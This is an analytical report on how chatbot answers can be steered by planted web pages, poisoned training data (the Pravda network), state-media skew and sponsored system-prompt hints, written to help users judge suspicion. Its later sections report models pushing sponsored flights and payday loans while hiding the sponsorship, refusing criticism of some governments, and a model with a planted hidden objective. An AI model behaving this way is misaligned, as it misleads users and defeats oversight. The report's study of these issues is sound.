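Planting a false claim in training data is slower. The outsider has to publish a lot of text, wait for developers to collect it for their next model, and hope the developers' filters don't remove it. If this works, the model may repeat the claim even when it isn't searching, and it won't show the user a link to the source.

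Both routes are easier where there is a data void, which is a subject with few reliable sources. If newspapers and a regulator have written about the recall, the chatbot can compare the dealer's pages with theirs. If the only official notice is a scanned document that search engines can't read, the dealer's pages may be all it finds. An outsider can also create a void by inventing an event, since honest publications have no reason to write about something that never happened.

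Planted claims also spread through other people's websites. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, identified 919 outside sites with pages linking to a pro-Russian network's articles in one year. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages cited the same network. A chatbot can also pick up a falsehood from an article that debunks it. *Stochastic lies*, an audit of three chatbots in October 2023, suggests this as one reason only 64% of Perplexity's answers about the war in Ukraine fully agreed with experts. Outlets tied to the Kremlin made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references.

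A user can sometimes work out where a claim came from. If it disappears when search is turned off, as most of Grok's voting recommendations did in the ballot study, it probably came from web pages. A claim about something that happened after the model's training ended must have come from search or the conversation.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. It is separate from the Pravda.ru sites. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network probably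 exists to influence AI models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) went further and called the infiltration deliberate. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. For each claim it wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

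Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 American bioweapons laboratories in Armenia.

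| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tests in April) |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral |
| Repeated the falsehood | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two studies differ widely on how often chatbots repeated falsehoods but not on how often they linked to Pravda. Much of the difference in repeated falsehoods probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for its three kinds of prompt, but suppose chatbots repeated the falsehood in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to leading ones and 70% of answers to malicious ones. The average would be 33%, even though someone asking a neutral question would face the same 5% risk that Alyukov and colleagues found. Also, a person who sets out to produce propaganda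 isn't deceived when the chatbot supplies it.

The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

The choice of test can greatly affect the results, as with the false story that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. The neutral wording may have helped, but so may the timing, because NewsGuard had publicised the falsehood a month earlier and chatbots could now find a debunking. In November, UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed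 the story. Retesting well-known falsehoods is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will handle new ones.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming should produce Pravda links in answers to every kind of question. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no links in 96 answers about widely debunked claims, 14 in 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in 160 answers about obscure claims. This pattern fits data voids better than a general change in what the models had learned about the war.

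But data voids can't be the whole explanation. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links, and on three questions it cited Pravda in all eight of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. Every chatbot faced the same shortage of good sources, so how Copilot searched or filtered pages must have mattered too.

A data void also doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign, since it explains why a chatbot picked a page but not why anyone wrote it. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would focus on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. That is weak evidence against a campaign, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without looking for them. When a chatbot repeats one of these stories as fact, the answer may still be motivated misinformation that serves the Russian state, even if the state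 never planned for a chatbot to find the story.

NewsGuard's evidence of intent is suggestive but incomplete. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one propagandist had that aim, but not that the network's operators did. The network's tiny readership is consistent with either an attempt to reach AI systems or a wasteful propaganda operation. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

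Pravda's own pages also seem to account for a minority of the falsehoods in both studies. NewsGuard's percentages imply that about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a Pravda story containing one. Two of the chatbots don't cite sources, so the number that relied on Pravda could be higher. In the other study, 21 answers supported a falsehood, but only four of them used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini repeated falsehoods most often, in 13.5% of its answers, and never linked to Pravda. The lack of a suspicious link is therefore poor evidence that an answer is free of propaganda, especially since Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere.

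NewsGuard has a financial interest in the problem, which is a reason to look closely at its choice of questions. It sells source ratings to the public, and four days after the audit appeared, it announced a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign propaganda (NewsGuard, 2025).

### Newer tests of foreign propaganda

NewsGuard later worked with the broadcaster NPR on a test that produced less alarming results, which deserve some extra confidence because they did little to help NewsGuard's sales. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. The chatbots, tested in mid-July 2026, debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why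 Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. A search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, although Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's. Users who avoid chatbots for fear of foreign propaganda may therefore be no safer with a search engine.

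Some failures were easy to miss. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. A user could have caught the error by looking for the article, but checking only the magazine's reputation would have made the claim seem credible.

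Google objected that such questions are rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the failure rate as the risk in everyday questions, but the test still helps compare products on difficult subjects.

Live search has made chatbots more useful but also more exposed to planted pages. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of responses containing a false claim in NewsGuard's August audits rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots gained access to the web. Part of the increase reflects the end of refusals, but among the questions chatbots did answer, the rate of false claims still rose from 26% to 35%.

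Headlines about propaganda often combine different measures. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western chatbots, but the gap came mainly from refusals. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a think tank's finding that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of answers about global conflicts. The think tank examined the sources chatbots cited, and a chatbot can cite a state outlet to contradict it.

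### Political sites that look like local news

Outsiders who influence a chatbot's answers can be domestic, and they don't have to spread outright falsehoods. In an audit that Politico published in September 2026, NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer disclosed that a cited site was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text.

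ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, with the other chatbots in between. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so a chatbot that treated every site alike would cite them more often. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that AI companies favour the left.

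These figures don't measure how often the answers were false. NewsGuard also chose questions that involved the sites, so ordinary election questions might produce fewer such citations. And NewsGuard sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But NPR reported much the same problem a month later. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported that ChatGPT was picking up sites of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

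Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers to NPR, about half the total. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

Nothing here suggests that OpenAI wanted McCann to win. But Google's better result suggests that companies can do something about such sites. Fallis's account of disinformation implies that if OpenAI learned of the problem and did nothing because the answers suited it, the outsider's agenda would become partly OpenAI's own.

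### State media in the training data

A government can influence a foreign company's model without targeting it, by controlling what newspapers and broadcasters publish at home. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web text collected in Uyghur. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. A developer who collects everything available in a language may therefore collect a lot of text that presents one government's view.

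*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies to trace this influence into models. Commercial chatbots answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom. The paper describes this cross-country result as correlational, so the result alone can't show that media control caused the difference. People who write in those languages might, for example, have other reasons to praise their governments.

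The researchers ran their audits in 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, later gave newer models the first half of phrases from state media and found that they supplied the second half substantially more often than the older models had. The problem has therefore not obviously faded. But a model that can complete a slogan won't necessarily present it as true, and newer models may just memorise more text of every kind.

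If a chatbot praises a government more in that government's language than in others, users should suspect the government before the chatbot's maker, which may have inherited the skew from its training data. Developers can reduce the skew by filtering that data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the model's developers filtered Russian-language text because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, leaving mostly the state's position online.

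Government restrictions may also affect what chatbots refuse to write. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a July study by Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's decisions. The study found that major models, including American ones, were more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders or governments. For example, Anthropic's Claude agreed to write pamphlets criticising Trump and King Charles but refused to write them about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

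Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has no obvious motive for protecting the Thai king. The refusals could come from one-sided training text, or from caution about countries where such a pamphlet might put someone in danger. The board itself warned that developers could extend illegitimate speech restrictions "intentionally or not". The pattern is good evidence that these governments' restrictions reach users abroad, but weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic wanted that.

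### What a user can check

The most useful check is often to open the page the chatbot cites, because sometimes it doesn't support the answer. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources. If the page about the heater doesn't mention recalls, its owner isn't to blame for the chatbot's denial.

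If the page does make the claim, the user can look for its owner. An "about" page may name a publisher, and if it doesn't, local reporters may have traced one. The *Juneau Independent* looked into two new sites covering Alaska's Senate race and found a Republican-aligned group behind one of them. A recent registration date is another warning sign. NPR never discovered who ran the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, but its list of stories showed that it covered only one candidate. A "consumer news" site that publishes only praise for one heater is also suspicious, whoever owns it.

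The user should then look for a source that could have learned the truth independently, which for a recall is the regulator's own list. If a search turns up no reliable source on the subject, the user has probably found a data void and should treat a confident answer with caution. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better.

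Asking a rival's chatbot is quick, but its answer is easy to misread. Suppose one heater in ten gets recalled, and a chatbot wrongly denies a real recall 30% of the time but never invents one. After one denial, the probability of a recall falls from 10% to 3.2%. A denial from a second chatbot with independent sources would reduce it to 1%. But if both chatbots use the same pages, and the second repeats the first one's mistake 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 2.9%.

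Different links don't guarantee different sources either. In a 2026 test, NewsGuard asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited an article on AmigoNews.net, part of a network of fake news sites, that put the number at 8 million, about a third of Taiwan's population. A user who compared the two answers would have found chatbots from two companies citing different websites for roughly the same falsehood. In NPR's test, by contrast, ChatGPT warned that the petition figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

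Agreement between rivals is more useful for judging the chatbot's maker. Suppose the user knows that the recall happened, and the false denial from the company's chatbot has raised the suspicion of steering from 2% to 17%. The user then finds that a rival's chatbot denies the recall too. If the company had steered only its own chatbot, the rival's would make the same mistake perhaps 5% of the time. If the mistake came from pages that both chatbots read, the rival's might repeat it 60% of the time. The second denial therefore lowers the suspicion to just under 2%.

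This clears the company only of steering its own chatbot. The company could still have written the misleading pages, and its rivals' chatbots would then repeat the denial as readily as its own. The user would need to find out who published those pages and whether the heater company paid for them.

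## Which facts about the maker should raise or lower suspicion?

The heater company has a reason to pay for misleading pages, since a recall costs it sales. But almost every company would gain from some false answer, and most never arrange one. So the user also has to ask whether the company could have altered the answer and whether it would have expected to get caught.

### Motive, control and exposure

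Suppose 1,000 companies run chatbots that answer questions about their own products, and 20 of them steer the answers. All 20 gain from answers that flatter their products, but so would, say, 95% of the other 980. Learning that a company would gain therefore multiplies the odds that it steers by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which raises a user's suspicion from 2% to 2.1%. A company's interests are more useful for deciding how suspicious to be about each subject before seeing any answers, and the user shouldn't count them again after finding an error that flatters the company.

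Knowing who controls each part of the system narrows the list of suspects. A company that trains its own model can influence any part of the system. A shop that rents a model can write the system prompt and choose which pages the chatbot searches, but usually can't change the model's training. An advertiser that buys a labelled box under the answer may want to change the answer but have no way to do so.

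A company that weighs its risks will steer only if

$$G > q \times L$$

where *G* is what it gains, *q* is the probability of exposure and *L* is what exposure would cost. Say that flatly denying the recall would bring in $200,000 of sales. The recall list is public, so the chance of exposure is perhaps 50%, and fines and lost customers would cost $5 million. The expected loss is $2.5 million, and the denial is a terrible idea. Leaving the recall out of shopping advice might bring in only $50,000. But few people would notice, and fewer could prove that anyone meant it, so the chance of exposure might be 0.5% and the expected loss $25,000. A calculating company would therefore omit the recall and never deny it.

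People don't always weigh the risk of getting caught, as Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa suggest. A high risk of exposure should therefore lower suspicion of a careful company more than suspicion of an impulsive owner.

### What an interest does in medicine

The best measurements of how interests affect research findings come from medicine, where readers often know who paid for a study. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other sponsors.

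The makers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and the evidence for the second as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, and the confidence interval for that ratio was wide (0.64 to 2.93).

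If distortion explained the whole gap in results, about 21% of the makers' favourable results (1 − 1/1.27) would have come out differently under another sponsor. The real share may be smaller, because companies may sponsor trials of products they expect to succeed. The cancer drug study that Goldman cites gives a ratio of about 1.5 for avoiding an unfavourable conclusion, so anyone who knew only that study would probably overestimate the effect.

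The makers' studies looked no worse on most standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Yet their conclusions were less likely to agree with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and word the conclusion. For example, a company could test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's and report the result accurately.

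That lesson applies to chatbots. If a company's heater is cheap and pretty but prone to overheating, a chatbot that compares heaters only on price and looks will also pass a line-by-line fact-check. The figure of 1.27 doesn't apply, because the trials in the review all concerned products that someone was selling, while most questions to a chatbot don't affect its owner's income. Anyone can repeat a question to a chatbot for free, whereas repeating a trial may cost millions, so a chatbot's maker runs a greater risk of exposure. But the maker can change the answers at any time, which isn't possible with a published trial.

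### When the law supplies the motive

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require chatbots offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that endangers national security or harms the country's image. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. It also requires a second set of questions, some about China's political system and history, of which the model may refuse no more than 5%. Developers therefore have to produce answers that officials will accept to some political questions, because they can't block them all.

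These rules reverse the usual effect of exposure, because a Chinese company risks more by leaving its chatbot unrestricted than by restricting it. The company also has a motive to restrict the chatbot and control over it. A user should therefore start out highly suspicious on the subjects the rules cover, even before looking at the refusals that Pan and Xu measured. The rules give no reason to distrust the same chatbot about heaters. Moving a model abroad doesn't remove the problem. The Measures don't apply to an American firm that runs a Chinese model for American customers, but the model keeps whatever its developer trained into it.

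Under President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that the order defines ideological bias broadly, to include concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. A company that wants federal contracts thus has a reason to adopt the administration's idea of neutrality. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company may find it easier to train one model for everyone.

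The order also encourages vendors to disclose their system prompts, specifications or test results, which can meet part of the neutrality requirement. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to ask vendors for documents about their models and for a way to report bad answers. An agency may therefore learn more about a model than the public does.

In late 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes to look for signs that companies had given in to political pressure. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots hadn't moved noticeably to the right. That is evidence against the idea that their makers were rewriting answers to please the administration, although a quiz about globalisation and abortion wouldn't detect a change in what a chatbot says about one official.

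The law can also lower suspicion. Hiding a sponsor or a product's defect may break American rules against deceptive advertising, so any company that sells heaters in the United States has more to lose if it is caught.

### Adverts in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of adverts in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and describes labelled adverts that appear below the answer. By the end of August, adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This income gives OpenAI a growing motive to let adverts influence answers.

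OpenAI's promise that advertisers won't influence answers is weak evidence on its own, because a company that let them do so would promise the same thing. But the promise does make getting caught more damaging, since OpenAI would have to explain a broken promise as well as a biased answer.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that its advertising models and code are separate from those that write ChatGPT's replies. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible adverts, filters them and holds an auction. Another model then writes a neutral introduction to the winning advert. If this is accurate, advertisers can't buy a sentence in the answer, which is the kind of steering people worry about most.

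Keeping the advertising code separate from the model doesn't rule out every influence. The advertising system reads the conversation, so it has more to sell when the conversation is about things to buy. OpenAI could therefore earn more from a model that tends to turn questions about a cold bedroom into questions about heaters, even if that model favoured no brand. Separate code wouldn't prevent OpenAI from training for this, though nothing suggests that it has. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise adverts and those that align the model.

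As further reassurance, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But most people in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues didn't notice the chatbot's bias even when it labelled the sponsored books, so trust could stay high even if adverts influenced the answers.

OpenAI's advertising rules may also change. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) reported in August that they had changed four times since March. Allowing some health adverts doesn't necessarily break the January commitment to keep adverts away from conversations about health, because a vitamin advert can appear beside a recipe. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought the first adverts looked harmless but compared them to the early adverts on Google and Facebook, and noted that OpenAI had reserved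 the right to add new formats and buying models. In August the company said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users, and "native" adverts are usually ones that resemble the material around them. If adverts come to resemble answers, users will find it harder to tell whether OpenAI is keeping its promise.

### How models treat a sponsor's hint

Other companies can put a sponsor's wishes directly into the system prompt. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The prompt suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and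 Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

In another experiment, the user asked for a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsored flight, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. Claude almost never described the sponsored flight more warmly than the one the user had requested, so a user watching for sales talk would rarely have noticed any.

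A calculating company would choose this pattern, but the models probably didn't produce it deliberately. Their training may have penalised false facts more than omissions.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten newer open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. These rates are uncertain because language models graded the replies. Two other graders put the open models' rate at 65% and 71% for the same replies.

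Maier and colleagues also varied the money at stake. When the site's commission rose from 1% to 20%, the rate at which GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight changed by at most 7 percentage points. When the user's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, the rate rose by about 80 points. The model followed the hint when the customer seemed able to afford the flight, and the site's income made little difference, so the aim behind the recommendation came from whoever wrote the prompt.

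The most alarming result concerns a user in financial distress. The prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. Both OpenAI models did so in all 100 of their replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, which would also have counted a reply that warned against payday loans. The researchers read 30 replies and concluded that such mistakes affected fewer than 2%. That sample is too small to support the conclusion, because even if none of the 30 contained a mistake, the true rate could be nearly 10%. The overall finding would still hold at that error rate.

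A user can prevent some of this steering. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the open models' sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%. The paper's title credits the table, but asking for the cheapest acceptable flight alone cut the rate to 2.4%, so most of the drop may have come from the focus on price. Someone worried about a heater's safety would have to ask for a table with a column for recalls, and the chatbot would have to fill it in honestly.

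The booking sites were simulated, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. The results can't be used to judge whether adverts influence ChatGPT's answers. But they show that an operator can steer a chatbot without special skill, because one mild sentence in the prompt is often enough.

### Owners with political aims

An owner who campaigns in public has a known motive, but may have little control over its chatbot's answers. Brookings included two chatbots from conservative social networks in its quizzes. Gab's chatbot, Arya, gave conservative answers to almost every question and scored at the far right of both quizzes. Truth Search, from Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, all conservative, yet scored as liberal on both.

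Brookings attributes this to Truth Search running on Perplexity, another company's search engine. Truth Social seems to have changed little besides the sources. A user who looked only at the owner, or only at the links, would have guessed wrong about the answers.

Even an owner who trains the model may get inconsistent results. Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when Brookings repeated them. Musk had publicly promised to fix an answer he disliked from Grok, which had moved to the right on one quiz since earlier tests but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Brookings admits the quizzes are crude, but a company set on a particular result would presumably want it on both.

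Gab loses nothing if someone shows that its openly partisan chatbot, Arya, is conservative, because its customers want that and other readers can discount what Arya says. Users have more to fear from an owner with strong political aims who presents a chatbot as neutral.

### Reassurance and what it costs to fake

A reassuring fact about the maker should lower suspicion only if a maker with an agenda would have found it hard to produce. Anyone can publish a page of principles, but letting a critic choose the test questions is much riskier for a company with something to hide, so it should lower suspicion more.

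Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their own chatbots. Publishing a false version would be risky, because users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its real prompt and can compare the two. But a company could publish an honest prompt and still steer the chatbot through training or the choice of search results. A chatbot may also not follow its prompt. Wu and colleagues found that even when they instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A published prompt also omits the instructions that other businesses add when they build on the same model.

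Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how a company wants its models to act. They are easy to write and don't show that the model complies, but they give critics a standard to hold the company to. If a specification forbids favouring the company's own products, the company can't later defend a biased answer as a design choice.

Developers' own tests of political even-handedness vary a lot in value. Brookings criticises OpenAI for giving little detail about how it wrote its 500 test prompts and no way to reproduce the work. A company can easily get a good score on questions that nobody else can see. In November 2025 Anthropic published the prompts and grading method for its test, on which models from Google and xAI scored slightly higher than Claude. That test deserves more confidence because outsiders can repeat it and because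 the result didn't favour Anthropic's own model. Developers can still train a model to do well on a public test, and a model can avoid showing a lean by not answering, as Gemini did on both of the Brookings quizzes. These political tests also don't cover other subjects, such as heaters.

Transparency ratings measure how much a company discloses, whatever the disclosures contain. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Companies keep secrets for many reasons, including competition and copyright lawsuits, so a low score is weak evidence of steering. Suppose 95% of companies that steer their AI's answers would score badly, as would 80% of those that don't. A bad score would then raise a 2% suspicion of steering to only 2.4%, while a good score would lower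 it to 0.5%.

Outside audits are the hardest of these to fake, provided that the auditor chooses the questions and can publish a bad result. An auditor paid by the maker, like researchers in a sponsored drug trial, may carefully test the wrong thing. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, describes outside checks on ChatGPT's adverts for a selected group of advertisers. These "brand safety" checks are meant to keep adverts away from material that could embarrass the advertiser. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) presents similar work as a way to build advertisers' confidence. Such work may build that confidence without showing whether an advertiser's money affects the answers. Even a good audit covers only the version and subjects that the auditor tested.

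A quick correction with an explanation is weak evidence of honesty once a newspaper has found the error, since a company with an agenda would also want the story to end. It is stronger evidence when the company found the error itself, the error had been helping it, and the explanation includes details that outsiders can check. If the heater company wrote to every customer its chatbot had told there was no recall, it would have to pay for a lot of refunds, which few companies would do just to look honest.

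### Two makers compared

Suppose two invented companies, Calder and Northfield, each run a chatbot that recommends heaters. Calder makes heaters, so the user starts with a 5% estimate of the chance that it steers the answers. Northfield makes none but earns a commission from one brand, so the user starts at 2%. Both companies write their own system prompts, so both could steer the answers. The table lists the facts the user then learns, with a rough guess at how much each should multiply the odds of steering.

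| Fact | Calder | Odds | Northfield | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Published in full, and matches what users extract | × 0.8 | Published without the "partner content" added to each conversation | × 3 |
| Its own fairness test | Good score on public questions, some about heaters | × 0.8 | Good score on secret questions about politics | × 1 |
| Outside testing | A consumer group chose the questions and found no slant | × 0.2 | The terms of service forbid it | × 2 |
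| Correction | Found a false denial itself and wrote to 3,000 customers | × 0.3 | Fixed a false denial an hour after a newspaper reported it | × 1 |

Calder's figure falls from 5% to about 0.2%, and Northfield's rises from 2% to about 11%. A user who considered only which company sells heaters would have wrongly trusted Northfield over Calder.

Some of these facts may share a cause. One cautious lawyer at Northfield could be responsible for both the unpublished content and the ban on testing. If the ban therefore multiplied the odds by only 1.2, Northfield's figure would be about 7%. Calder's figure depends heavily on the consumer group's test. If Calder had paid for that test and could have blocked publication, the good result would be almost no evidence in its favor, and Calder's figure would be about 1%. Northfield could change its figure most by publishing the partner content, which might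 be something harmless, such as a list of delivery times.

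## Can questioning or auditing a system expose a hidden agenda?

A user who wonders what is in Northfield's partner content will probably start by asking the chatbot. A reply of "yes, I have instructions to favour one brand" does not settle the matter, because the system produced it in the same way as the answers the user already doubts.

### What a chatbot can report about itself

In May 2025, Grok was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, including in reply to a question about HBO's name changes. When Fortune asked why it had raised the topic there, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide narrative as real, according to *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025). This was at least partly right, since xAI later confirmed that an employee had changed Grok's prompt (Newsday, 2025). Grok's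 description of the instruction is harder to believe, because its reply about HBO had expressed scepticism about the narrative it said it was told to accept.

Three months later, Grok gave equally confident explanations of why X had briefly suspended its account. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that Grok attributed the suspension to its statements about genocide in Gaza and accused Musk of "censoring me". Grok gave other users different explanations, including technical bugs and wrong answers that people had flagged. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason. He had an interest in saying so, but he was probably right that Grok lacked this information, because suspending an account doesn't change the model's weights.

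A chatbot can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it reads, as Grok did in February 2025 with the instruction about Musk and Trump. It has no comparable record of its training or of decisions at the company, so if a user asks about those, it writes something plausible. In May 2025, for instance, Grok may simply have echoed what people on X already suspected.

Leading questions can make an AI system apologise for things it hasn't done. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologised for advice about hiring a giraffe, although the conversation was new and it had given no such advice.

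Models can also confess to hidden aims they don't have. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the same yes-or-no questions to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and to a version in which researchers had planted a hidden objective. Both answered yes when asked if they had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if they had a "secret objective". Neither question helped to tell the two models apart, so a "yes" to the first had a likelihood ratio of about 1. On a set of questions about four planted behaviours, the ordinary Llama falsely confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time, but two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

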